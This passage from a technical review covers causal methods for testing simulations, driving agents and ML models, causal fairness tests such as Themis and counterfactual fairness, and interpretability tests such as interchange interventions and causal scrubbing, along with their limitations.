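The study of transmissibility is the best evidence that adjustment works. Clark and colleagues randomly assigned a dominant virus variant to each of the 156 places, so that differences between variants were mixed up with differences between populations. They then estimated how many more infections a rise in transmissibility would cause in each place, and compared the estimates with controlled runs. With all 4,680 runs, a regression that ignored the populations had a typical error of 20%. Adjusting for susceptibility and for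 contacts at home, school and work reduced the error to 5.5%.

Adjusting for location alone was also valid according to the graph, but it left only 30 runs per place, all with similar transmissibility, and the error rose to 51.5%. A tester can therefore have a correct graph, make a valid choice of variables, and still get a worse estimate than with no adjustment. The saving in runs is also smaller than it looks, because the 200 runs don't include the researchers' earlier work to choose the shape of the regression, when they varied one parameter at a time and watched the infections.

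The most striking fault was a vaccination bug. In a simulated population of 50,000, giving priority to the elderly raised the number of people vaccinated by more than 480,000. Covasim's developers confirmed that they had fixed the problem in the next version. The researchers had changed only the vaccination policy between runs, so nothing confounded the comparison. They didn't need a causal graph, so the result is evidence for metamorphic testing in general.

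Two of the other results are weaker than they appear. For the heart cell, the expectations came from an earlier analysis of the same model, so the passes show that two analyses agree but are little evidence that the model describes a real heart. For the line patterns, the researchers tested whether the window's width affects the number of polygons per unit of area, and they took any confidence interval containing zero to mean no effect. When the width rose from 9 to 10, the interval ran from about −30 to +29. Theory predicts only about 3 polygons per unit of area at that setting, so a test with an interval this wide would pass almost any program.

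In the Java studies, the researchers knew which bugs they were looking for. The variance method added up the weights of a whole list instead of the requested part. The tests caught this only after the researchers inserted code to read and set the denominator, an intermediate value not normally accessible from outside the method. The date method ignored the user's region and could return week 1 instead of week 53. The researchers ran all the tests on 1 January 2010, a date known to trigger the bug.

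### Driving agents, interactions and hidden variables

*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and to four agents that drive in it. Two were trained machine-learning models that relied on sensor data such as camera images. The other two were "privileged" agents, which received the road layout and the positions of other road users directly from the simulator. The researchers used 432 existing driving scenarios, each with two cars and two versions of CARLA. A run took 13 minutes on average, so it helped that the same runs could be used for three different tests.

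One test checked CARLA's scoring program. A driver's score is the share of the route completed, times the share driven inside the lane, times a penalty factor such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. Completion and lane-keeping interact, meaning the effect of each on the score depends on the other. A regression that included this interaction recovered every penalty the data covered. Without the interaction, the estimated penalty for hitting a vehicle was 0.482 instead of 0.6 for one trained agent, and correct code failed two tests.

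Another test examined how the agents themselves responded to a change of car. Human drivers adapt to a new car, so the researchers expected that replacing the usual Lincoln with a small BMW would not change the number of infractions. Both trained agents, which had learned to drive only in the Lincoln, did worse in the BMW. Their average penalty factor, which is 1 for a drive without infractions, fell by about 0.11. The result was similar when the researchers used only half the data, chosen so that no scenario appeared with both cars. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the developers intended the agents to drive other cars.

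One privileged agent also failed this test because it drove slightly better in the BMW. Some scenarios started with the car already committing an infraction, for example just in front of a red light, and this happened less often with the smaller BMW. The failure was due to these unrealistic scenarios rather than a fault in the agent.

The last test checked whether a newer version of CARLA needed more computing time for each simulated second. Heavy traffic can affect both simulated time and computing time, but the logs didn't record the amount of traffic. The researchers therefore used route length as an instrumental variable, which is a variable that affects the outcome only through the cause under study and is unrelated to the hidden confounder. In an invented example, if each extra kilometre adds 100 seconds of simulated time and 450 seconds of computing, then each simulated second takes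 4.5 seconds of computing. This calculation assumes that the relationships are linear.

By this measure, the new version was slower with all four agents. For one trained agent, the figure rose from 4.5 to 6.8 seconds. The researchers then obtained the missing traffic figures, partly by modifying the software, and adjusted for traffic directly. Compared with the directly adjusted results, the instrumental-variable estimates had a median error of 0.31 seconds, and estimates that ignored traffic had a median error of 0.001 seconds. Foster and colleagues call the instrumental-variable verdicts reliable, but for one of the four agents the method indicated a slowdown where direct adjustment found no significant difference. Ignoring traffic gave the same verdict as direct adjustment every time. Traffic evidently caused very little confounding in these runs, so the study can't show how well the instrumental-variable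 method works when confounding is strong.

### CART, which chooses tests

A causal graph can also help a tester decide which tests to run. In *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues (2024) present CART, a tool that searches for dangerous situations. They used it to test Pylot, a driving system based on neural networks, in the CARLA simulator. Each scenario has sixteen settings, including the type of road, the weather and the car's target speed. The car must meet six safety requirements, such as keeping to the centre of the lane and not hitting pedestrians.

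CART repeats three steps:

1. It infers a causal graph from the statistical dependencies in past runs and fits an equation to each variable.
2. It takes the most dangerous tests so far, picks a setting to change in each, and uses the equations to predict the outcome for every possible value. For example, it might predict the distance to other vehicles if the target speed were 40 km/h.
3. For each of these tests, it runs only the variant with the worst predicted outcome in the simulator, and adds the result to its data.

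After learning from 50 runs, the causal model had an error of 5 to 6% when predicting how close new tests would come to a violation. SAMOTA, an earlier tool that makes such predictions with ordinary machine learning, had an error of about 15%, although it was slightly better at ranking the tests by danger. In two-hour sessions that began with data from 100 past runs, CART found 13.7 violations on average, SAMOTA 8.8 and random testing 5.3. With only 39 past runs, CART found 11.0 and SAMOTA 9.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Reasoning-Based Software Testing* (Giamattei, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2023) reports that a simpler forerunner of CART also found more collisions than two rival methods on the same driving system.

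In all these experiments, the verdict came from limits that people had fixed in advance. A test counts as a violation if, for instance, the measured distance to another vehicle falls below a threshold. The graph doesn't affect that decision, so CART is a way of choosing tests more than an oracle. This makes errors in the graph less serious. A wrong arrow may waste a run or steer the search away from a dangerous scenario, but it can't cause a test that ends in a collision to be recorded as a pass.

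### How much of this work concerns learned models

*Applications of Causality in Software Testing* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) reviews 27 studies published up to 2025. Only two are about deep neural networks, and four are about autonomous driving. Most of the rest deal with ordinary programs, often with finding the line or function that caused a known failure. Seventeen studies use causal methods for debugging and eight for designing tests. The review probably missed some relevant research, because its searches required terms such as "software testing" in the title or abstract, and people who work on machine learning may describe similar work differently.

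Testing a learned model also usually requires only part of the method. A tester can usually set a classifier's inputs directly and run it in a fraction of a second. If only one input changes, nothing confounds the comparison, and the tester needs the graph only to determine the expected result. The comparison of the two cars was unconfounded in this way when every agent drove every scenario in both. Adjusting for confounders becomes useful when runs are slow, as in a driving simulator, or when the tester has only logs.

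With photographs, a tester cannot switch rain on directly, because the classifier's only input is pixels. The tester needs a simulator or edited pictures, and an edit may change other things besides the rain.

### Errors in the graph

Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because an arrow means that there is some effect, of any size, positive or negative, while a missing arrow means that there is none. Clark and colleagues therefore advise testers to start with arrows between all the variables and delete an arrow only if they are certain it doesn't belong. Testers can immediately delete arrows from outputs to inputs, and usually those between inputs, since the tester sets the inputs before the run.

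The experiments with random programs support this advice. As the number of wrong arrows grew, the tests caught proportionally fewer of the planted faults, and missing arrows did more damage than extra ones. An extra arrow usually makes the program adjust for a variable unnecessarily, which does little harm. If an arrow is missing, the program may fail to adjust for an important variable, and then even tests of correctly drawn relations can give wrong results. In the braking example, a tester who forgot the arrow from rain to braking would get the misleading figure of +2 m.

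But keeping an arrow just to be safe is a problem when the tester is looking for shortcuts. The graph can produce the test that a hospital tag should not affect the diagnosis only if it has no arrow from the tag to the diagnosis. If the tester keeps that arrow, the generated test instead requires the tag to change the diagnosis, so a sound classifier would fail it.

This kind of false alarm occurred in the study of the Java date method. The researchers had drawn an arrow from the estimated maximum length of the text to the text itself because they thought the program would cut off anything longer. When the test failed, they discovered that the program makes room for longer text. The failure with the line patterns had a similar explanation. The number of polygons per unit area did depend on the width of very small windows, but the researchers attributed this to geometry and concluded that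 the expectation should apply only above a minimum size.

A failed test can mean that either the system or the graph is wrong. Clark and colleagues recommend inspecting the code first and reviewing the graph if no bug turns up. This advice is hard to follow for a neural network, because nobody can read its weights like code. Statistical measures can show how strong an overlooked confounder would have to be to overturn a result, but not whether one exists.

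Algorithms that infer a graph from data would save the tester the work of drawing it, and eight of the studies that Ma and Eisty reviewed use some form of this. However, Foster and colleagues warn that inferred graphs show the system's actual behaviour instead of its intended behaviour, and so include its bugs. This makes such a graph circular as a specification if the data come from the system under test. Suppose an algorithm analyses the runs of an X-ray classifier that relies on the hospital tag. It will probably find an arrow from tag to diagnosis, because the tag does affect the classifier's output. Tests generated from that graph would pass the faulty classifier and fail a repaired one. A graph learned from an old version can still reveal that a new version behaves differently, but someone has to decide which version is right.

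Inferred graphs can also misrepresent the system. Different graphs can imply the same statistical dependencies, so the data alone may not determine which way an arrow points. One graph that CART learned has an arrow from road type to target speed. Both are settings of the test scenario, and the guidelines of Clark and colleagues would normally exclude an arrow between them. CART's predictions were still accurate enough to find violations, so accurate predictions are weak evidence that the arrows are right.

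### Causal models as requirements

Developers can instead draw the graph from domain knowledge before there is a system to learn from. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn and colleagues (2025) propose making this part of requirements engineering, the stage of a project at which developers establish what a system has to do. Their workflow uses experts' general knowledge to build a causal model, then derives specific requirements for the machine-learning model and its data from it. They demonstrate the workflow on an industrial fault detection system. The paper is a proposal for future research and doesn't show that projects using the workflow have fewer faults.

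In the braking example, such requirements could apply to a model that learns to predict stopping distances. Because braking and rain both have arrows to distance, the model's prediction must fall when the braking gets stronger and rise when the road is wet. Paint colour has no arrow to distance, so it must make no difference to the prediction. The arrow from rain to braking leads to a requirement for the data, which must include enough strong braking on dry roads and weak braking on wet ones. Developers who know this before they collect the data can schedule the necessary test drives, whereas a tester who finds the gap afterwards can only extrapolate.

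These requirements assume that the model should respond to each input as the real stopping distance does. That is reasonable if engineers will use the predictions to choose how hard a car brakes, but a model doesn't always have to follow the causes to predict accurately.

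## When a model ought to follow the causes

When air pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls and a storm often follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes this example from Jeffrey (1969). The barometer does not cause the storm, so a correct causal graph has arrows from pressure to both the barometer and the storm, but none from the barometer to the storm. A test based on that missing arrow would require a forecast to stay the same when only the barometer reading changes, so any forecasting model that made good use of a barometer would fail the test.

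A tester therefore has to ask whether a model needs to follow the causes. It does if its predictions guide an action that changes the outcome, if it has to keep working when conditions change in certain ways, or if some influence on its output is forbidden.

### Accurate predictions from non-causes

Under standard assumptions, the smallest set of features that contains all the information a table has about a target is the target's Markov boundary. It consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In the earlier example of a disease that raises blood pressure, the boundary contains blood pressure, which is an effect of the disease, and age, which is another cause of blood pressure. Neither causes the disease, so a tester who allowed models to respond only to causes would reject one that always predicts the disease correctly.

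In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) trained models on 3,450 artificial tasks with known graphs. Restricting a model to the features in the target's Markov boundary lowered the median error by 35% for ridge regression, but by only 2% for LASSO, which discards many features by itself. Leaving out a feature from the boundary did more harm than adding an irrelevant one. A target's effects belong to its boundary, so developers who remove them to satisfy a causal test can expect worse predictions, at least while conditions stay the same.

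Many researchers expect models that rely on causal features to predict better when conditions change, because a mechanism such as smoking damaging the lungs should work the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks, each with data from several domains, such as different groups of people. For predicting diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models restricted to causes, both in the original domains and in new ones. Giving models the effects as well as the causes also improved accuracy in new domains.

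In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the datasets with the largest gaps. Many of the supposed causes were the features whose relationship to the target changed most between domains, while many other features were stable. This suggests that Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some features or that there were hidden common causes. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory, which guarantees only the best worst-case error, assumes that the data include all direct causes, and allows arbitrarily large changes to the features. But they doubt that real tabular datasets meet these conditions.

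Machlanski and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with artificial data in which y = ax + s·br + noise, where x is a cause of y, r is a feature they treat as non-causal, and s is 1 in the training data. The table gives expected squared errors for a simple version with one feature r, where a = b = 1 and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1.

| s in the new data | Model using x and r | Model using x only |
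|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The causal model outperforms the model that uses both features only if the association between r and y loses more than half its strength. If the association reverses, the model that uses both features does much worse. A requirement that a model "survive changed conditions" is therefore too vague to test. Developers have to say which relationships might change, and by how much.

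### Predictions that guide an action

A person can rely on a barometer when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because the umbrella has no effect on the weather. But pushing the mercury back up would not prevent a storm. The hospital in the pneumonia project was closer to the second situation, because its decisions changed the care that patients received.

The causal requirement applies to the effect of the action, not to every feature. A doctor choosing a treatment may use a fever to identify the illness, even though the illness causes the fever. But the doctor also needs to know what the treatment will do, and a model is faulty for this purpose if its estimate of that effect is mixed up with earlier doctors' habits in choosing whom to treat.

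*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) shows that a model can be better for prediction but worse for causal inference. In its case study, the researchers trained models on data from an observational study of lung cancer. One model used all the features, including a collider, which is a common effect of two other variables. On another observational study, it predicted slightly better than a causally constrained model that left out the collider. The constrained model did better on a randomized trial because omitting the collider gave a less biased estimate of the effect of smoking.

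### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a general link between adapting to change and knowing the causes. Their agent learns of a change in its environment and has to choose a policy without retraining. Its regret δ is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy:

δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy]

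The changes are local interventions, such as setting a variable to a fixed value or shifting it by a fixed amount, and random mixtures of these. If the agent has zero regret under all of them, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence its utility. If its regret is small but not zero, its choices determine an approximate model, in which errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret bound δ and weak arrows may be missing.

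The proof uses the points at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose an agent bets on whether there will be a storm, without seeing the weather, and wins one point if it is right. A tester announces that she will force the pressure low with probability q and otherwise prevent the storm. If low pressure brings a storm 80% of the time, the probability of a storm is 0.8q. The best bet changes from "no storm" to "storm" when this probability reaches 0.5, at q = 0.625. If the agent switches there, the tester can work out the 80% from its bets alone.

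Repeating the procedure with high pressure gives a different probability, so the agent's bets reflect an arrow from pressure to storm. If the tester forces the barometer low and then high, the probability doesn't change, so the bets reflect no arrow from barometer to storm.

This also answers the barometer objection. An agent with low regret may rely on the barometer in ordinary conditions and ignore it after learning that someone has moved the mercury, so its forecast should respond to the reading only in ordinary conditions. A test that changes the reading without telling the model about the tampering can't distinguish a robust forecaster from a naive one.

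The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on all the environment's variables, including those it can't observe, and the best policy must depend on the state of the environment. The result also excludes rare, finely balanced environments, such as those where a variable affects the spread of an outcome but not its average.

The result also assumes that the decision affects utility only directly, without changing the environment. This holds for a classifier but not for a sprinkler controller, whose decisions change how wet the lawn is. According to *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026), the assumption limits the result to a very small set of tasks. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction.

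Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a related result for agents that pursue goals over several steps, assuming only that their average regret is low. An observer can approximately recover the effects of such an agent's actions from its choices, but generally can't recover counterfactuals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that agents that pursue only immediate results can behave optimally without a model of how the environment changes from one step to the next.

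A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects to the phrase "world model" because the theorem shows only that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses such a model internally. The post also calls it unnatural that the agent is told of each change directly, since a real agent would have to notice it through its senses. Richens and Everitt respond to this kind of concern by arguing that adapting to an unknown change is harder than adapting to a known one, so it requires at least the same knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that the agent is told of changes and examines what it must remember if it sees only its own history.

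The main difficulty for a tester is that the theorem assumes the model is robust. To establish that a model has low regret under every intervention, the tester would have to know the best decision under each one, which is the oracle problem again. High accuracy on ordinary data doesn't establish robustness either. Richens and Everitt point out that one generally can't tell from such data whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features, yet a model that adapts to changes in both must have learned which causes which.

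### Changing the protected attribute and nothing else

Researchers have worked out causal requirements in the most detail for fairness. The barometer objection is weak here, because if a lender must not let race influence its decisions, it doesn't matter whether race would improve the predictions.

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents Themis, a tool that tests programs for causal discrimination. A program discriminates causally against an applicant if changing only the protected attribute, such as race, changes the decision. The causal discrimination score is the share of all possible inputs for which this happens.

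Themis generates random applicants and runs the program on each one before and after changing the protected attribute. It stops when the margin of error is small enough. The margin is z√(p(1 − p)/r), where p is the score so far, r is the number of applicants tried, and z depends on the desired confidence. At 95% confidence, 385 applicants are enough for a margin of 5 percentage points, whatever the score.

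This test can catch discrimination that a comparison of approval rates would miss. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a lender that approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, but many applicants would get a different decision if only their colour changed. They tested 20 versions of eight decision programs, and 12 of those versions came from earlier work on avoiding discrimination. Some techniques meant to remove discrimination failed badly, and the worst discriminated against 98% of the inputs in part of the input space.

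According to Galhotra and colleagues, Themis needs no oracle because the equality of the two outputs serves as one. Themis therefore checks a metamorphic relation. But the user still has to decide which attributes should make no difference. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that a cat-recognition program should discriminate between cats and dogs, and they leave it to the user to exclude that characteristic from the test.

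Themis's causal score can't detect indirect influence. If a program ignores age but favors applicants with more savings, and older applicants have more savings, it approves them more often but still scores zero for age. Galhotra and colleagues recommend also comparing approval rates on realistic applicants to check for this effect.

### Changing what follows from it

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a test that includes indirect influence. It asks what the model would have predicted for the same person if they had belonged to another group and everything that depends on group membership had changed accordingly. With A for the protected attribute, X for the other features, U for the background factors and Ŷ for the prediction, a model is counterfactually fair if

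P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

for every person, every prediction y and every other value a′. Calculating the right-hand side takes a structural causal model, and the tester first has to infer the person's background factors from their data. A model that uses only features not influenced by A, directly or indirectly, passes automatically.

Some accounts mix up the two tests. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) illustrates counterfactual fairness with a loan decision that stays the same when race or gender changes, "provided all other attributes remain constant", but that condition belongs to the test in Themis.

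The two tests can reach opposite verdicts. Suppose a college uses an entrance exam on which purple applicants score 10 points below their ability because their schools prepare them less well, while green applicants score at their ability. A purple applicant who scored 70 therefore has an ability of 80. Themis would compare this person with a green applicant who also scored 70. The counterfactual test would raise the score to 80, because a green applicant of the same ability would have been better prepared.

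| College's rule | Decision for this applicant | Green, score 70 (Themis) | Green, score 80 (counterfactual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit anyone with 75 or more | Reject | Reject: passes | Admit: fails |
| Add 10 points for purple applicants, then admit anyone with 75 or more | Admit | Reject: fails | Admit: passes |

The calculations don't show which test is right. The college needs Themis if it must treat applicants with equal scores equally, and the counterfactual test if it must not pass on a disadvantage caused by the schools. Kusner and colleagues also mention path-specific versions of the counterfactual test, which forbid some routes of influence and allow others. For example, the college might have to correct for poor schooling but not for an applicant's choice of subjects.

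Kusner and colleagues tried their definition on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades. The typical error was 0.873 with all features, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.918 and 0.929 for two models designed to be counterfactually fair. The model without race and sex would pass Themis for both, since it never receives them. But under the researchers' causal model, its predictions still changed with race, because race influenced the exam scores and earlier grades that the grade-predicting model used. The predictions hardly changed with sex, which had little influence on those scores.

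Researchers disagree about whether this test needs a causal model. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that a counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, which requires only equal rates of each prediction across groups. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for an unconfounded model of university admissions. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the claim that the two are equivalent.

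Parity alone does not make an algorithm counterfactually fair. The lender that chose purple applicants at random and green ones by savings satisfies parity, but a green applicant with large savings would have had only a 30% chance of being chosen if they had been purple. Rosenblatt claims only that such an algorithm can easily be modified to become counterfactually fair.

### Models that data cannot tell apart

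The verdict of the counterfactual test depends on the causal model, and data may be unable to show which causal model is right. Suppose a lender must not discriminate by health. Let A be an applicant's health score and X their income, both measured as differences from the average on some scale. Good health can raise income, and a high income can buy better health. Here is one model for each direction, with all variables following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution:

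- Health affects income. A has variance 1, and X = A + noise, where the noise has variance 1.
- Income affects health. X has variance 2, and A = X/2 + noise, where the noise has variance 1/2.

In both models, A has variance 1, X has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. For Gaussian variables with the same means, these numbers determine the joint distribution. The models therefore produce data with the same distribution, and collecting more records cannot distinguish them.

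Suppose a program predicts from income alone, Ŷ = X, and an applicant has A = 1 and X = 3. If health affects income, the applicant's noise term is 2, and setting A to 0 lowers income to 2. The prediction changes, so the program fails. If income affects health, setting A to 0 leaves income at 3, so the program passes. Themis would pass it in either case, because it uses no causal model and holds income fixed. Under the second model, the program is counterfactually fair but lacks demographic parity, since its predictions are still correlated with health.

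A tester can rule out one causal direction for an attribute such as age, because income doesn't affect how old someone is. Hidden common causes are harder to rule out. For example, growing up in a poor region could lower both health and income without either affecting the other.

An experiment that changed people's health would distinguish the two models above, if anyone could run it. But Kusner and colleagues warn that even experiments on every variable can't generally confirm the equations that counterfactuals require. Suppose each person has a hidden coin U, equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one model, X = U for everyone. In a second, X = U for green people and 1 − U for purple people. In both models, half of each group has X = 1, even if an experimenter assigns the colours. Yet a program that predicts from X is fair to everyone under the first model and unfair to everyone under the second.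 Nayebi found the same limit for agents.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that a tester must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and decide what makes a world close to the actual one. For example, "the same applicant, but of another race" could mean an applicant with a different name on the form or one who had a different childhood.

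### How much hidden confounding a verdict survives

A tester who can't find the right causal model can still check whether the verdict holds under a range of models. In the college example, suppose only c points of the 10-point gap result from group membership, and the rest come from a hidden common cause, such as the region where applicants grew up. The counterfactual score of the applicant with 70 points is then 70 + c. The simple rule treats this person unfairly if c is at least 5, so the verdict holds as long as the hidden cause accounts for no more than half of the gap.

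*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) applies this idea to compliance decisions. The researchers recalculated a measure of unfairness as they varied the assumed strength of hidden confounding from 0 to 1.5. One verdict of non-compliance required the measure to exceed 0.05, and the lower end of the measure's 95% confidence interval was still about 0.21 at the strongest setting. On the 1,000-record German Credit dataset, the lower end never fell below 0.172. The paper fairly describes the verdict as robust to "modest levels" of hidden confounding, since stronger confounding could still overturn it.

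*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) searches over the hidden variables and equations that could have produced the data, instead of assuming a particular strength, and reports a range for the fairness measure. A wide range means the data aren't enough to answer the question. The paper also warns that different definitions of counterfactual fairness can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system, so people can still dispute the choice of definition even when the range under one definition is narrow.

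A tester may also be uncertain about the arrows themselves, a problem that *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) addresses. It describes two measures that a tester can compute for any graph. The positive switch rate is the share of unfavourable decisions that become favourable in the counterfactual, like the college's rejection under its simple rule. The negative switch rate is the share of favourable decisions that become unfavourable. If these rates vary greatly across plausible graphs, the verdict depends on the choice of graph.

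Hidden confounding can distort some measures of disparity more than others. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) assumes there is none, as much of the earlier work does. It explains that a certain kind of hidden confounding would not affect its measure of the total disparity between groups but could distort its measure of the direct disparity, which requires interventions on the other features. A tester therefore needs stronger assumptions to determine whether a disadvantage arises directly or through another feature, such as income, than to measure only the total disparity.

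Researchers have also begun to test methods for making models fairer. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) uses causal graphs to check whether these methods work reliably across datasets and learning algorithms. The paper discusses an earlier proposal to randomly alter a causal graph and generate variants of a dataset from it, so that a developer can see whether a method still helps when the data arise in a slightly different way. The choice of alterations matters as much as the range of confounding strengths. Someone who knows how the applicants got their scores has to judge which alterations are plausible.

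## Comparing a network's internal computation with a known algorithm

The causal graphs in the last two sections describe the world outside the machine-learning model. A causal model can also describe a computation, with a variable for each intermediate result and arrows from each result to the later steps that use it. For some tasks, such as adding numbers, a tester can write a known correct algorithm as a causal model and check whether a network carries out the same steps.

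Different algorithms can give the same answers, so correct outputs don't show which algorithm a network uses. To test for a known algorithm, researchers change the network's internal values during a run and compare the effect with the one expected from that algorithm.

### Swapping a partial sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. To test this, a researcher does the following:

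1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record its internal state at the place where S should be.
2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the state at that place with the recorded one.
3. Let the network finish and read the output.

If the place holds S, the network now adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12. An output of 6 would mean the place has no effect on the answer, and 15 would suggest it already holds the whole sum. This swap is called an interchange intervention.

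One successful swap is weak evidence, because a network that keeps b + c at that place would also output 12, from 1 + (5 + 6). If the recorded run is on (4, 5, 9) instead, the hypothesis predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, while the rival algorithm predicts 1 + (5 + 9) = 15. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the outputs to agree for every pair of inputs, both for this place and for the place that holds c. If they do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way.

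Even for single digits there are a million pairs, so researchers usually test a sample. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Other ways of looking inside a network provide less information. A probe, which is a small model trained to read some quantity from the network's internal states, can succeed even if the network never uses that quantity. An attribution score shows how much a part of the network contributes to the output but not what that part represents.

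Geiger and colleagues applied the method to classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A program based on formal logic had produced the labels, so the researchers knew an algorithm that always gives the right answer. A classifier built on the language model BERT got 88% of a difficult test set right, and an older kind of network got 46%. The interventions showed that the BERT classifier partly followed this algorithm, but gave no evidence that the older network did.

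### The alignment map

A network rarely stores a variable in a neuron of its own. For example, in a hypothetical network with variables S and c, one neuron holds p = 2S + c and another holds q = S − 2c. The next layer then computes S + c as (3p − q)/5.

| Run | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3), unchanged | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| (4, 5, 6), unchanged | 24 | −3 | 15 |
| (1, 2, 3) with p from the second run | 24 | −3 | 15 |
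| (1, 2, 3) with q from the second run | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| (1, 2, 3) with S from the second run | 21 | 3 | 12 |

Swapping either neuron alone fails, although the network does use S. To swap S, the researcher first has to compute it from both neurons, as (2p + q)/5, and c as (p − 2q)/5. An alignment map φ is a reversible function of this kind, which rewrites the network's state so that each variable of the algorithm has its own coordinates. The state after the swap is

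φ⁻¹(S from the second run, everything else from the first run)

Researchers don't usually know in advance how the algorithm's variables map onto the network's state. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduces distributed alignment search (DAS) to find this map. Researchers train a rotation of the network's state so that swapping parts of the rotated state between inputs produces the outputs the algorithm predicts. They then measure how often the swaps do so on other pairs of inputs.

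### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a related test, in which the hypothesis predicts that the behaviour will stay the same. If a place holds only S, replacing its state during the run on (1, 2, 3) with its state from a run on (0, 3, 8) should leave the output at 6, because S is 3 in both. If the output changes, the place also holds something else that matters, perhaps c.

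One way to test a hypothesis about a network's computation is to replace all the internal states that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable and check whether the network's behaviour stays the same. Researchers have used this test to study how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another model classifies sequences of parentheses. Passing is more informative if the hypothesis allows many replacements, since a hypothesis that allows none can't fail.

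### Matching any network to any algorithm

The alignment map is also the method's main weakness. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, researchers can match any network to any algorithm for its task, under conditions that they consider reasonable:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as there are for texts.
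- Different inputs produce different internal states in every layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Suppose a network has memorised the sum for every combination of three digits and never computes a + b. Each input still produces a different internal state, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from the state and calculate S itself. After the swap, the reverse map has to supply a state that the rest of the network turns into 12, and the third condition guarantees that such a state exists. The network then passes every swap, even though the map has done the addition.

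Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, language models with 31 to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences. For example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, and the answer is Juana. The algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. The researchers matched this algorithm to models of every size, although the two smallest never learned the task. The match was perfect even for untrained models, whose weights were still random. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

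The second task is to decide, given two pairs of objects, whether both pairs match or both differ. With linear maps, accuracy for a small trained network dropped sharply in the third layer, so a researcher might conclude that the network no longer held the variables there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, but it also exceeded 80% on an untrained network.

Not every map was learnable in practice. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object and compares everything at the end. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

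### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Several explanations can pass even without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and accepts either case.

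Méloux and colleagues studied a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical steps, for 45,543 explanations overall. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched each algorithm's variables. Both algorithms had matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, 159 in total.

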